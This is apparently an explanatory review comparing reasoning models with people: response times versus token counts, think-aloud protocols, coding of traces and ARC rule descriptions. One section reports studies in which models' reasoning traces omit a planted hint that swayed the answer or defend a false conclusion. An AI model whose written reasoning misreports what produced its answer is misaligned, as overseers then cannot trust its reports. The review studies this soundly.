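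Problem length alone can produce a correlation between people's solution times and models' token counts, even if neither people nor models have to think harder about longer problems. People need more time to read a longer problem, and models tend to write longer traces about it, for instance because they restate the facts.

A partial correlation removes this effect. Researchers fit a line that predicts log response time from log problem length, and keep the residuals, which are how much more or less time each problem took than is usual for its length. They do the same for tokens and then correlate the two sets of residuals. The same result follows from three ordinary correlations:

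partial *r* = (*r*(time, tokens) − *r*(time, length) × *r*(tokens, length)) / √((1 − *r*(time, length)²)(1 − *r*(tokens, length)²))

Suppose length correlates with time at 0.7 and with tokens at 0.6. If time and tokens correlate at 0.42, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so length could account for the whole correlation. If they correlate at 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.18/0.57, or about 0.32.

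The adjustment can also remove too much. A puzzle with five premises takes longer to read than one with three, but it may also take more reasoning, and a partial correlation removes both effects.

### Seven kinds of problems

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's times with the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released early that year. They used seven tasks. One was the ARC grid puzzles. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reused the other six and list their sizes:

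| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in numerals and in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning, such as working out an order | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about causes | 144 | 58 |

According to Hu and Wang's summary, the correlation between people's response times and the model's token counts averaged 0.57 within a task. Across tasks, using the average time and average token count for each task, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

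The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. It rests on only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. The tasks also differ enormously in how much work they involve. A grid puzzle takes many more steps than a short sum, so almost any solver that works in steps would take longer on the puzzle, as people do.

Reading time may also explain part of the match between people and models. Hu and Wang found a between-task correlation of 0.89 for two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Of their six tasks, the intuitive judgments took the most effort for both people and models, but those problems are written as brief stories, which take longer to read than an arithmetic problem.

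Correlations within a task are better evidence because they compare problems of the same kind. They varied from 0.27 for relational reasoning to 0.43 for syllogisms, and were higher for some other tasks.

### Choosing the better explanation

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) repeated the comparison on abductive reasoning problems, which ask for the best explanation of something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with people having to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver has two options for what happened in between, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the better explanation.

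Arthur chose this task because nothing in the form of the story about Alec shows how hard it is. The form of a syllogism can show this, so a model might have learned that syllogisms with "some" and "not" are difficult and write more about them without doing any more reasoning.

The study had 160 items, and 120 American adults answered 40 each. The two explanations in an item differed in length by at most one word. The items as a whole ranged from 19 to 70 words, however, and their length correlated with response time at 0.67. Arthur therefore reported partial correlations, for seven reasoning models and for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which DeepSeek-R1 was developed:

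| Model | Correlation with people's times, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (told to think step by step) | 0.20 |

All eight are unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 could be, so the study doesn't establish that training a model to reason makes its effort resemble people's.

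No model could predict the human times perfectly, because the times are noisy. Arthur estimated the noise by repeatedly splitting the participants into two halves and checking how well one half's times predicted the other's. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for about 35% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained.

Trace lengths are noisy as well. In the main analysis, each model answered once, always picking its most probable next token. Arthur then had three of the models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the trace lengths over 10 or 25 runs. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. It rose less for DeepSeek-R1, and that increase could be due to chance. Studies that use a single run may therefore understate the resemblance.

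Some of the shared effort probably comes from ambiguous items. On items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right 49% of the time, which is about chance. Arthur takes such shared failures as a sign that the models hadn't just memorized the answers, which seems reasonable. But if neither explanation is clearly better, any solver that keeps weighing the two until it settles on one will take longer, however it weighs them.

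### Words that don't exist

The resemblance largely disappeared in a task that depends on the look and sound of words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two earlier experiments with invented Italian words. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 native speakers. In one, people chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer to an invented one.

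Chen and colleagues gave the same items to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini three times, with and without an instruction to answer as a young Italian. The eight resulting correlations between reasoning tokens and people's response times ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest, for o4-mini, was statistically significant. If there were no link, eight independent tests would still have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result. The second experiment gave another hint of a link for o4-mini, which wrote more about the items on which people's choices were more evenly split. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such link.

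The study could easily have missed a modest correlation. With 50 items, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. Three runs may also be too few, since Arthur needed 8 to get a stable result for DeepSeek-R1 and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Still, there is good reason to expect a weaker link here. People seem to judge invented words by familiar letter patterns. In the first experiment, a simple program called fastText, which represents a word by its overlapping strings of letters, made the same choice as a participant 66% of the time. The five language models in the study did so 49% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Language models receive words in tokens that may cut across those patterns. GPT-4o, for instance, receives the invented word "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". If a model doesn't pick up the cues that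 make an item easy or hard for people, there is no reason to expect it to work longer on the items that take people longer. Each item also has only three words, so differences in reading time could add little to any correlation.

### Shared difficulty or shared steps?

Token counts rise with difficulty even when the difficulty estimates use hardly any human data. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) used an item response model to estimate the difficulty of 820 new problems from the scores of 53 test takers. Of these, 52 were language models at various effort settings, and the other was a group of people working with AI. The average number of tokens, including those in the problem itself, rose roughly exponentially with difficulty.

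People also tend to take longer on problems that are hard for them. If the same problems are hard for both people and models, people's times and models' token counts will correlate without any further similarity. In Arthur's study, people's accuracy on an item correlated with the models' at 0.67. Suppose difficulty for people correlates with their times at 0.8, and difficulty for models correlates with their token counts at 0.8. If nothing else connects the two, times and token counts should correlate at 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.8, or 0.43. Arthur found 0.42 when averaging the traces of all the models. The two values of 0.8 are invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but a correlation of this size doesn't require people and models to solve problems by the same steps.

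Marin Dujmović made a similar objection to de Varda and colleagues' study, arguing that a longer trip takes both a bird and a car more time, even though they move in different ways. In Hu and Wang's account of the exchange, de Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that people and models both fit their effort to the demands of the problem, not that they share an algorithm. That is a real similarity, but a weaker one than using the same strategy.

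Other critics doubted that trace length measures effort at all. Ivan Vankov and co-authors changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and they suggested that models may simply have learned to be wordy. Arthur's results count against the strongest version of this view. On the third of items hardest for people, GPT-OSS-20B got 69% right at high effort and 54% at low effort, so the extra work seems to have helped on those items.

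Hu and Wang tested whether the resemblance depends on the effort setting. Their correlations within tasks, which they didn't adjust for length, ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and were nearly the same at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting barely changed the length of the traces, and in arithmetic the average stayed almost exactly the same, so the correlations with people's times were bound to be nearly identical across settings.

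A related study by Hu and co-authors gives better evidence that training matters. When developers trained smaller models to imitate the traces of reasoning models, the smaller models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Writing at length is therefore not enough to produce a strong correlation.

Hu and Wang also compared particular kinds of sums, which comes closer to testing whether models and people follow the same steps. The models nearly always wrote more for the kind that took people longer, such as sums with three numbers instead of two. People were reliably slower when a sum in numerals required carrying, as in 47 + 38, but not when the sum was in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote significantly more for carrying in numerals. This match is more specific than a general link with difficulty. However,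 a significant effect in one format and a nonsignificant one in the other don't prove that the effect of carrying differs between formats.

Even if carrying affected models and people identically, they could still be using different strategies. To solve 47 + 38, one solver might add the units, carry the 1 and add the tens. Another might add 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, and combine 70 with 15. Both methods take more work here than for 42 + 35, where the units add up to only 7.

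### Tests that could tell strategies apart

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared different attempts at the same problem, so that the problem's difficulty couldn't affect the result. People spent less time on a problem when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while models wrote more.

The time people spend and the number of tokens a model writes can be highly correlated across problems, even if people tend to stop sooner when they get a problem wrong and the model writes more. In a made-up example, people spend 10 seconds on an easy problem when they get it right and 8 when they get it wrong, and 30 and 20 seconds on a hard one. A model writes 200 tokens on the easy problem when it gets it right and 300 when it gets it wrong, and 800 and 1,500 on the hard one. Both still put more effort into the hard problem.

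Wang concludes that trace length reflects how hard a problem is but not how people decide when to stop. Careless participants could produce the human half of this pattern by answering everything quickly and often wrongly, so the analysis should compare each person's times with that person's own average. If the difference remains, it concerns the decision to stop, and people and models could still take similar steps before that point.

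To compare the steps, researchers need problems that are equally hard for people and models but require different numbers of steps under rival strategies. Some relational reasoning problems meet these conditions. Suppose a problem states that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, and so on down through Dee, Eve and Fay. One version of the question is whether Ben is taller than Cal, and another is whether Ben is taller than Eve. The two versions are the same length, and nearly everyone should get both right.

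A solver that links the statements one by one needs one statement for Ben and Cal but three for Ben and Eve, so it should take longer on the second version. A solver that pictures all six people in a row and compares their positions should take no longer on the second version, and perhaps less time, because Ben and Eve are further apart. Psychologists have long known that people who have memorized an order like this usually answer faster about pairs that are further apart.

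If a model wrote more about the distant pairs while people answered them faster, that would be good evidence that they use different strategies. The overall correlation could still be high, because both might take longer on problems with more people in them. Traces of equal length would be harder to interpret, since a model can carry out some steps without writing them down.

### Reading times

Research on reading has already split human time into parts, and language models predict some parts better than others. People tend to spend longer on a word the less predictable it is. Researchers measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10. Better models don't necessarily predict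 reading better. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, confirmed that larger models predict reading times less well, and found that this isn't because they saw the test passages in training. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people reading sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Readers at first take the dog to be what the hiker found, and have to revise this at "was". The researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate how much surprisal slows reading, then predicted the slowdown in the difficult sentences from 409 sets of surprisal estimates, which came from many kinds of language models. The predictions were largely right when readers' eyes moved straight on to the next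 word, but none of the 409 sets could explain how much readers looked back and reread. Timkey and colleagues think that rereading reflects a separate process, in which people notice that they have misunderstood a sentence's structure and go back to repair it. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable model can account for the difficulty of such sentences, so the question is still disputed.

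## Do models' written steps resemble people's spoken thoughts?

The time a problem takes gives only indirect evidence of the steps used to solve it. Psychologists can get more direct evidence by asking people to say whatever comes to mind while they work and recording what they say, which is called a think-aloud protocol. A reasoning model also produces a record, its reasoning trace, so researchers can compare the two step by step.

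### What people can report

The think-aloud method was prominent in the early years of cognitive science. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used it to study how people reason about chess. Think-aloud data also informed their General Problem Solver, an early computer program meant to simulate human thought. These studies often had only a handful of participants because turning speech into usable data took so long.

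Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. If so, they can't report steps they don't attend to. For example, an adult who sees 7 × 8 can answer "56" but can't say how the number came to mind. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, gives this limit as a reason why think-aloud transcripts may be incomplete.

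What people say also depends on the instructions they are given. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrasted thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. Someone who has to explain a step must come up with a reason for it, and that reason may have played no part in the solution. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies found that plain thinking aloud did not change people's performance, but asking them for explanations improved it.

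A think-aloud protocol can show that people reached the same answer differently. *Tell Us What You Really Think* asked, for example, what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, but many people initially think "first". One person may say "second" at once, while another says "first, no, second".

There is some evidence that people's spoken thoughts contain information that their choices alone don't. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write small programs to predict how each of 72 people would choose between gambles. On average, the programs fitted new choices better when the language model had also seen what the person said. For 69% of people, adding their words also changed which family the best program belonged to, for example to one that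 weighs up each gamble separately before comparing them. But the search involves chance, so some of these changes might have occurred if the researchers had just run it again on the same data.

### From speech to a graph

To compare protocols, researchers divide each transcript into segments and assign each segment a code. The Game of 24 suits this well. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Here is a made-up protocol for 4, 7, 8 and 8:

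| Words | Code | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| "Eight plus eight is sixteen" | 8 + 8 | 4, 7, 16 |
| "Plus seven, twenty-three" | 16 + 7 | 4, 23 |
| "Plus four, twenty-seven, no" | 23 + 4 | 27 |
| "Four times six would do it, so I need a six" | Subgoal | 4, 6 (not reached yet) |
| "Eight over eight is one" | 8 ÷ 8 | 1, 4, 7 |
| "Seven minus one is six" | 7 − 1 | 4, 6 |
| "Times four, twenty-four" | 6 × 4 | 24 |

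The middle column shows the protocol as a sequence. To turn it into a graph, a coder draws a point for each set of numbers and an arrow for each operation. One path leads from the four starting numbers to 27 and stops, and another leads to 24. The subgoal is an arrow backward from 24 to the pair 4 and 6, because the player worked back from the target to a pair that would produce it. A player who started with 8 ÷ 8 and went straight to the answer would have a graph with a single path.

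Researchers can also use graphs to measure how closely two coders agree. The graph above has seven points and seven arrows. If a second coder missed the subgoal, a single change would turn one graph into the other. Dividing that one change by the total of 14 points and arrows gives a distance of 0.07, where 0 means the graphs are identical.

Wurgaft and colleagues used this scheme in what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They asked 640 Americans to think aloud while solving ten problems each, with three minutes per problem. About a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After these and other exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained.

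Two of the researchers coded 50 recordings by hand, which took about eight hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole set in under two hours, for $74. The model's graphs differed more from the researchers' graphs than the two researchers' graphs differed from each other, although the ranges overlapped.

People tried addition most often, closely followed by multiplication and subtraction. They tried division much less, which hurt their results. They solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. They set subgoals in only 9% of recordings. They succeeded 65% of the time when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none.

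Another 60 people solved some of the same problems without being asked to think aloud. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 49% for those who thought aloud, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds per problem but didn't noticeably change which problems were hard.

The study didn't test any language models on these problems, but it gives a human baseline to compare them with. For example, a model that worked backward from 24 on most problems would be solving them in a way that is unusual for people.

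### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

The largest direct comparison is Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature, in four groups:

- Four are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence.
- Five are ways of managing one's own reasoning, such as setting goals or judging what one knows. Psychologists call these meta-cognitive controls.
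- Seven are ways of organizing information, for example by cause or in a hierarchy.
- Twelve are operations, such as checking a step or going back to an earlier one.

The researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Ten are story problems with a calculation, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten describe a messy situation with several parties and no single right answer. They collected 1,346 usable think-aloud recordings from 236 people. Fifteen open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, solved each problem once, producing 450 traces. All the models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best current ones.

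GPT-4.1 then scored each element in every transcript and trace as 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Longer texts contain more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the text's word count and 368 is the median word count. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a model trace of typical length (475 words) and 2.04 in a typical human transcript (326 words).

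The first two columns of numbers below are average scores. The last two are the average for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, so a positive number means the element scored higher on average in correct answers.

| Element | People | Models | Link with success, people | Link with success, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 | +0.86 | +0.54 |
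| Putting steps in order | 1.09 | 1.82 | +0.65 | +0.32 |
| Building complex ideas from simple ones | 0.92 | 1.69 | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| Focusing on relevant details | 0.97 | 1.52 | +0.51 | +0.59 |
| Splitting up the problem | 0.86 | 1.52 | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Checking a step | 0.41 | 0.67 | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.61 | 0.94 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Judging one's own knowledge or ability | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
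| Awareness of the situation and other people | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 had higher scores there. The exceptions were the last two in the table and spatial organization, which hardly anyone used. Mostly the same elements were associated with success in both groups, led by forward reasoning, building complex ideas from simple ones, focusing on relevant details and splitting up the problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that any solver may need these elements for such problems, in which case their presence in both groups is poor evidence of a shared strategy.

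Some of the difference between the groups comes from how often they succeeded. GPT-4.1 judged 38% of people's answers correct, compared with about 80% of the models' answers, a figure inferred from their average scores. Among correct answers only, the scores for forward reasoning are 1.64 for people and 1.80 for models, a much smaller gap than in the table. For judging one's own knowledge or ability, models score higher than people (0.87 and 0.82), which reverses the order in the table. A clear gap remains for splitting up the problem, with 1.13 for people and 1.62 for models.

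People and models differ more when they get the answer wrong. People's transcripts were then much less coherent and contained more remarks about themselves, such as that they weren't good at this type of problem. Models' traces stayed almost as coherent, but checking fell from 0.79 in correct traces to 0.21 in incorrect ones. A reader could therefore often tell from a person's words that something had gone wrong, but would have to notice the lack of checking in a model's trace.

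Models also checked their work much less when there was no clear right answer. Their score for checking steps was 0.76 lower on the messy situations than on the story problems, and their score for judging progress was 0.72 lower. People's scores fell by only 0.16 and 0.08. Training on problems with checkable answers could explain this, since it rewards checking only where there is something definite to check.

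The order of the steps matters as well as their frequency. In a larger set of traces without human counterparts, models most often began by reasoning forward, while the traces most likely to succeed began by picking out the relevant details. The researchers then gave the models written instructions based on the successful orders. On open-ended problems, the five most accurate models improved by 9.7 percentage points, but across all problems the five least accurate got worse by 3.6 points. The comparison was with no instructions, so another careful plan might have helped the stronger models just as much.

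One problem shows how the setting can affect the scores. It begins by telling the solver that "you" feel hurt because a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant took this personally and said that quick replies were important to how she stayed connected. Olmo-3-7B wrote about the situation "the user described". Both identified a mismatch in communication styles. The participant got credit for awareness of herself and the situation, but the difference in scores may come from who each solver took "you" to be.

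### Models playing students who think aloud

A model's usual trace might differ from human speech only because nobody asked the model to sound like a person. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten university students who thought aloud while working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition, the model saw only the previous remark. In the other, it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

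The researchers converted each remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical remarks and near 0 for unrelated ones. The model's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to the students', or 0.19 with the extra information. It is hard to say how low that is without a comparison between two students at the same step. The result for coherence is clearer. The model's remarks followed what came before much more closely than the students' did, and the extra information doubled this gap.

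The model was also wordy. After a student said only "Two atoms", it wrote that it would go step by step and then worked through the whole problem. When the researchers asked it for the probability that the student would get the next step right, its estimates averaged 69%, or 83% with the extra information, but the students were right about 36% of the time. The overestimate fell to 6 and 20 points when the model only had to predict right or wrong.

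The smaller open model WizardLM-2-7B also produced overly coherent remarks and overestimated the students. Borchers and colleagues think models learn from polished solutions, which leave out a learner's hesitation and half-finished thoughts. But they used deliberately short prompts, and a model given examples of real student speech might do better. Like predictions of difficulty, the experiment tests what a model has learned about students, not how the model itself solves chemistry problems.

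### Schoenfeld's episodes

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher, created a different coding scheme. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), he developed it in the 1980s from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, exploring, implementing and verifying, and later added monitoring, in which solvers check their progress.

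*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth category for stating the answer and applied the scheme to 15 models on 100 olympiad-level problems. People labeled 7,067 sentences. GPT-5 gave the same label 86% of the time (κ, which corrects for chance agreement as error consistency does, was 0.83) and then labeled all 410,991 sentences.

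Reasoning models spread their work across the categories. DeepSeek-R1 used 36% of its tokens for implementing, 31% for analyzing, 10% for verifying and 9% for exploring. Phi-4, an ordinary language model, used 64% for implementing and almost none for exploring. Correct traces more often went from exploring to monitoring or back to analyzing. Traces with a large share of exploring, or that went straight from exploring to an answer, were more often wrong.

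The study had no human solvers, only people who labeled the models' sentences, so it can't show that people solve problems this way, even though this sounds like good human problem solving. The labels alone can't establish a resemblance either, because the coder had to put every sentence into one of eight categories, seven of which came from research on people. To find out whether models move between episodes as people do, researchers would have to record people solving the same 100 problems and code both sets in the same way.

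### Different kinds of record

People speak and models write traces under different conditions, even when the problems and codes are the same. People speak while they think, which limits how much they can say, and they skip steps they have practiced many times. A model doesn't have this limit, and developers have rewarded it for traces that lead to correct answers. Li, Kargupta and colleagues accept that people's unspoken steps may explain part of the models' higher scores.

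A model's written steps also have a different role from spoken thoughts. A person can solve a Game of 24 problem in silence, as the control group did, but a reasoning model uses its own text as input for what it writes next. Its steps are therefore more like working on paper, where a pupil writes down a carried 1 to use it later. A comparison with people's written work might be fairer, at least for problems that are hard to do in one's head.

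Automatic coding is another weak point. When Wurgaft and colleagues had two other language models code the recordings, the link between subgoals and success was weaker or not significant. Those models made more coding errors, but the result still depended on the coder. Some remarks, such as "There has to be some multiplication here", also fit none of the codes. In the study of 28 elements, GPT-4.1 might detect "logical coherence" more easily in a model's tidy prose than in a transcript without punctuation. Researchers could test this by rewriting model traces in the halting style of speech, keeping every step, and seeing whether the scores drop.

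### Does a trace report what produced the answer?

Comparing models' written steps with people's spoken thoughts assumes that the reported steps are related to the answer. A common way to test this in models is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, and researchers can check whether the written steps mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and co-authors in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

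Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what led to the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the faithfulness of a reasoning model's trace depends partly on where a cue about a preference appears and how it is conveyed.

A model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, even when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which a model may answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. The model must then be defending a false conclusion in at least one of the two traces. A model can also describe the method taught in school for a sum that it worked out another way.

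*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a pupil glances at a neighbor's answer, then compares the two decimals place by place and writes down only the comparison. The written steps are incomplete, but the pupil did carry them out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues against treating traces as explanations, but it too acknowledges a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

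People's reports are incomplete too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgments and instead explain them by general beliefs about how such judgments work. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another, and many people then give reasons for a choice they never made. But a 2021 experiment that recorded brain activity found that reports reflected the evidence behind the decision as well as the false feedback.

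People's explanations of their own reasoning also leave things out, so an omission in a model's trace does not prove that the model reasons unlike a person. This comparison is less effective as a defense of traces, because the human experiments mostly concern explanations given after the fact, which Ericsson and Simon had already distinguished from thinking aloud. If both kinds of report are unreliable, a resemblance between them is also weaker evidence about the underlying strategies, since a model could have learned from human text what a solution usually sounds like.

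Psychologists checked think-aloud protocols against independent records of the process, such as response times. With models, researchers can also change the report itself. In the Game of 24 example, they could replace "seven minus one is six" with "seven minus one is five" and let the model continue. If it still answered 24 without mentioning the error, the answer probably didn't depend on that line. Researchers could give people the same half-finished solution and see whether they catch the mistake, carry it forward or ignore it.

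## Right answers reached by unintended rules

Checking a trace line by line is slow. For puzzles that depend on a single rule, a solver can state the rule in a sentence, and researchers can compare the solver's stated rule with the one the designer intended. The ARC grid puzzles suit this comparison well because more than one rule may fit a puzzle's few examples.

### ARC and ConceptARC

François Chollet published ARC in 2019 as a test of abstract reasoning that needs hardly any learned knowledge. A solver only has to recognize objects, count and compare small quantities, and understand basic geometry, such as whether one shape contains another. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. People see the grids as pictures. Models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each color, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. The digits are arbitrary, so the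 intended rules never depend on them.

Many ARC puzzles are hard even for people, and solving one doesn't show that a solver could apply the same idea elsewhere. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote easier puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, and sameness. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 grids in total. In one sameness puzzle the solver keeps only the shapes that match, and in another only the lines that run in the same direction. Depending on the concept, people solved 83% to 97% of the grids and GPT-4 solved 3% to 33%, with three tries per grid.

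### Two rules that fit the same examples

Here is a made-up puzzle in the text format, with two examples and a test grid:

```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
220     000       011     000       440
000  →  000       000  →  000       000  →  ?
055     055       330     330       011
```

A person looking at the colors would probably say that the upper bar disappears. But in both examples the upper bar also has the smaller digit (2 versus 5 and 1 versus 3), so the rule could be to remove the bar with the smaller digit. The two rules give different answers on the test grid, where removing the upper bar leaves the blue bar (1) at the bottom, while removing the bar with the smaller digit leaves the yellow bar (4) at the top. If the test grid had a blue bar above a yellow one, both rules would give the same correct answer.

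Such coincidences are common when puzzles have few examples. Suppose a puzzle has two examples, and the designer picks the two colors at random for each. The upper bar will have the lower digit in both examples a quarter of the time, and the higher digit in both another quarter. Some rule about digits will therefore fit both examples half the time. With three examples, such a rule will fit them all a quarter of the time. On a new grid with random colors, that rule will give the right answer half the time.

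### The rules people and models state

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models OpenAI o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ConceptARC grids. The models received each puzzle once as text and once as images, and had to return the finished grid and the rule in plain language. The human rules came from unpublished data from the 2023 study, whose participants worked from images and described their solution only after getting a grid right.

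The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three categories. A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the designer's idea, a correct-unintended rule fits them without using that idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. One team member classified each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. When four team members independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules, with a κ of 0.70. The categories are therefore fairly reliable, though some cases are open to interpretation.

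In one puzzle, for example, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. One person wrote this rule, and Claude wrote it in slightly different words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color digit, and remove the first two. The judges classified this as correct-unintended because it fit the examples, although it produced the wrong test grid. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest shapes, didn't fit the examples.

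The table gives results at medium reasoning effort, with the models allowed to write and run Python code. The middle three percentage columns cover only correct grids. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, covers all 480 grids.

| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 57% |
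| Claude, text | 55% | 80% | 9% | 9% | 58% |
| Gemini, text | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 40% |
| Claude, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 24% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | at least 54% |

When the models were given the tasks as text, about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. However, the judges couldn't classify 19% of the human rules, mostly because the descriptions were missing or unclear. Leaving those rules out raises the human figure to 9%. If they had all been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

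Some of the models' unintended rules used the color digits, as in the puzzle with two bars. Others used a visible feature that happened to be correlated with the right answer. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, since the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, but it can fail because a thin cross on top of the pile would also fill little of its rectangle. When puzzles about such piles were presented as text, 71% of the models' rules that fit the examples were unintended.

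People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This was true even of unintended rules, so people and models probably depart from the intended rule in different ways.

Models also often changed their rule between attempts at the same grid. When each model tried 48 test grids three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The overall share of rules in each category hardly changed between attempts, so these shares describe a tendency across many puzzles rather than a fixed strategy for each one.

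### Why accuracy can mislead in both directions

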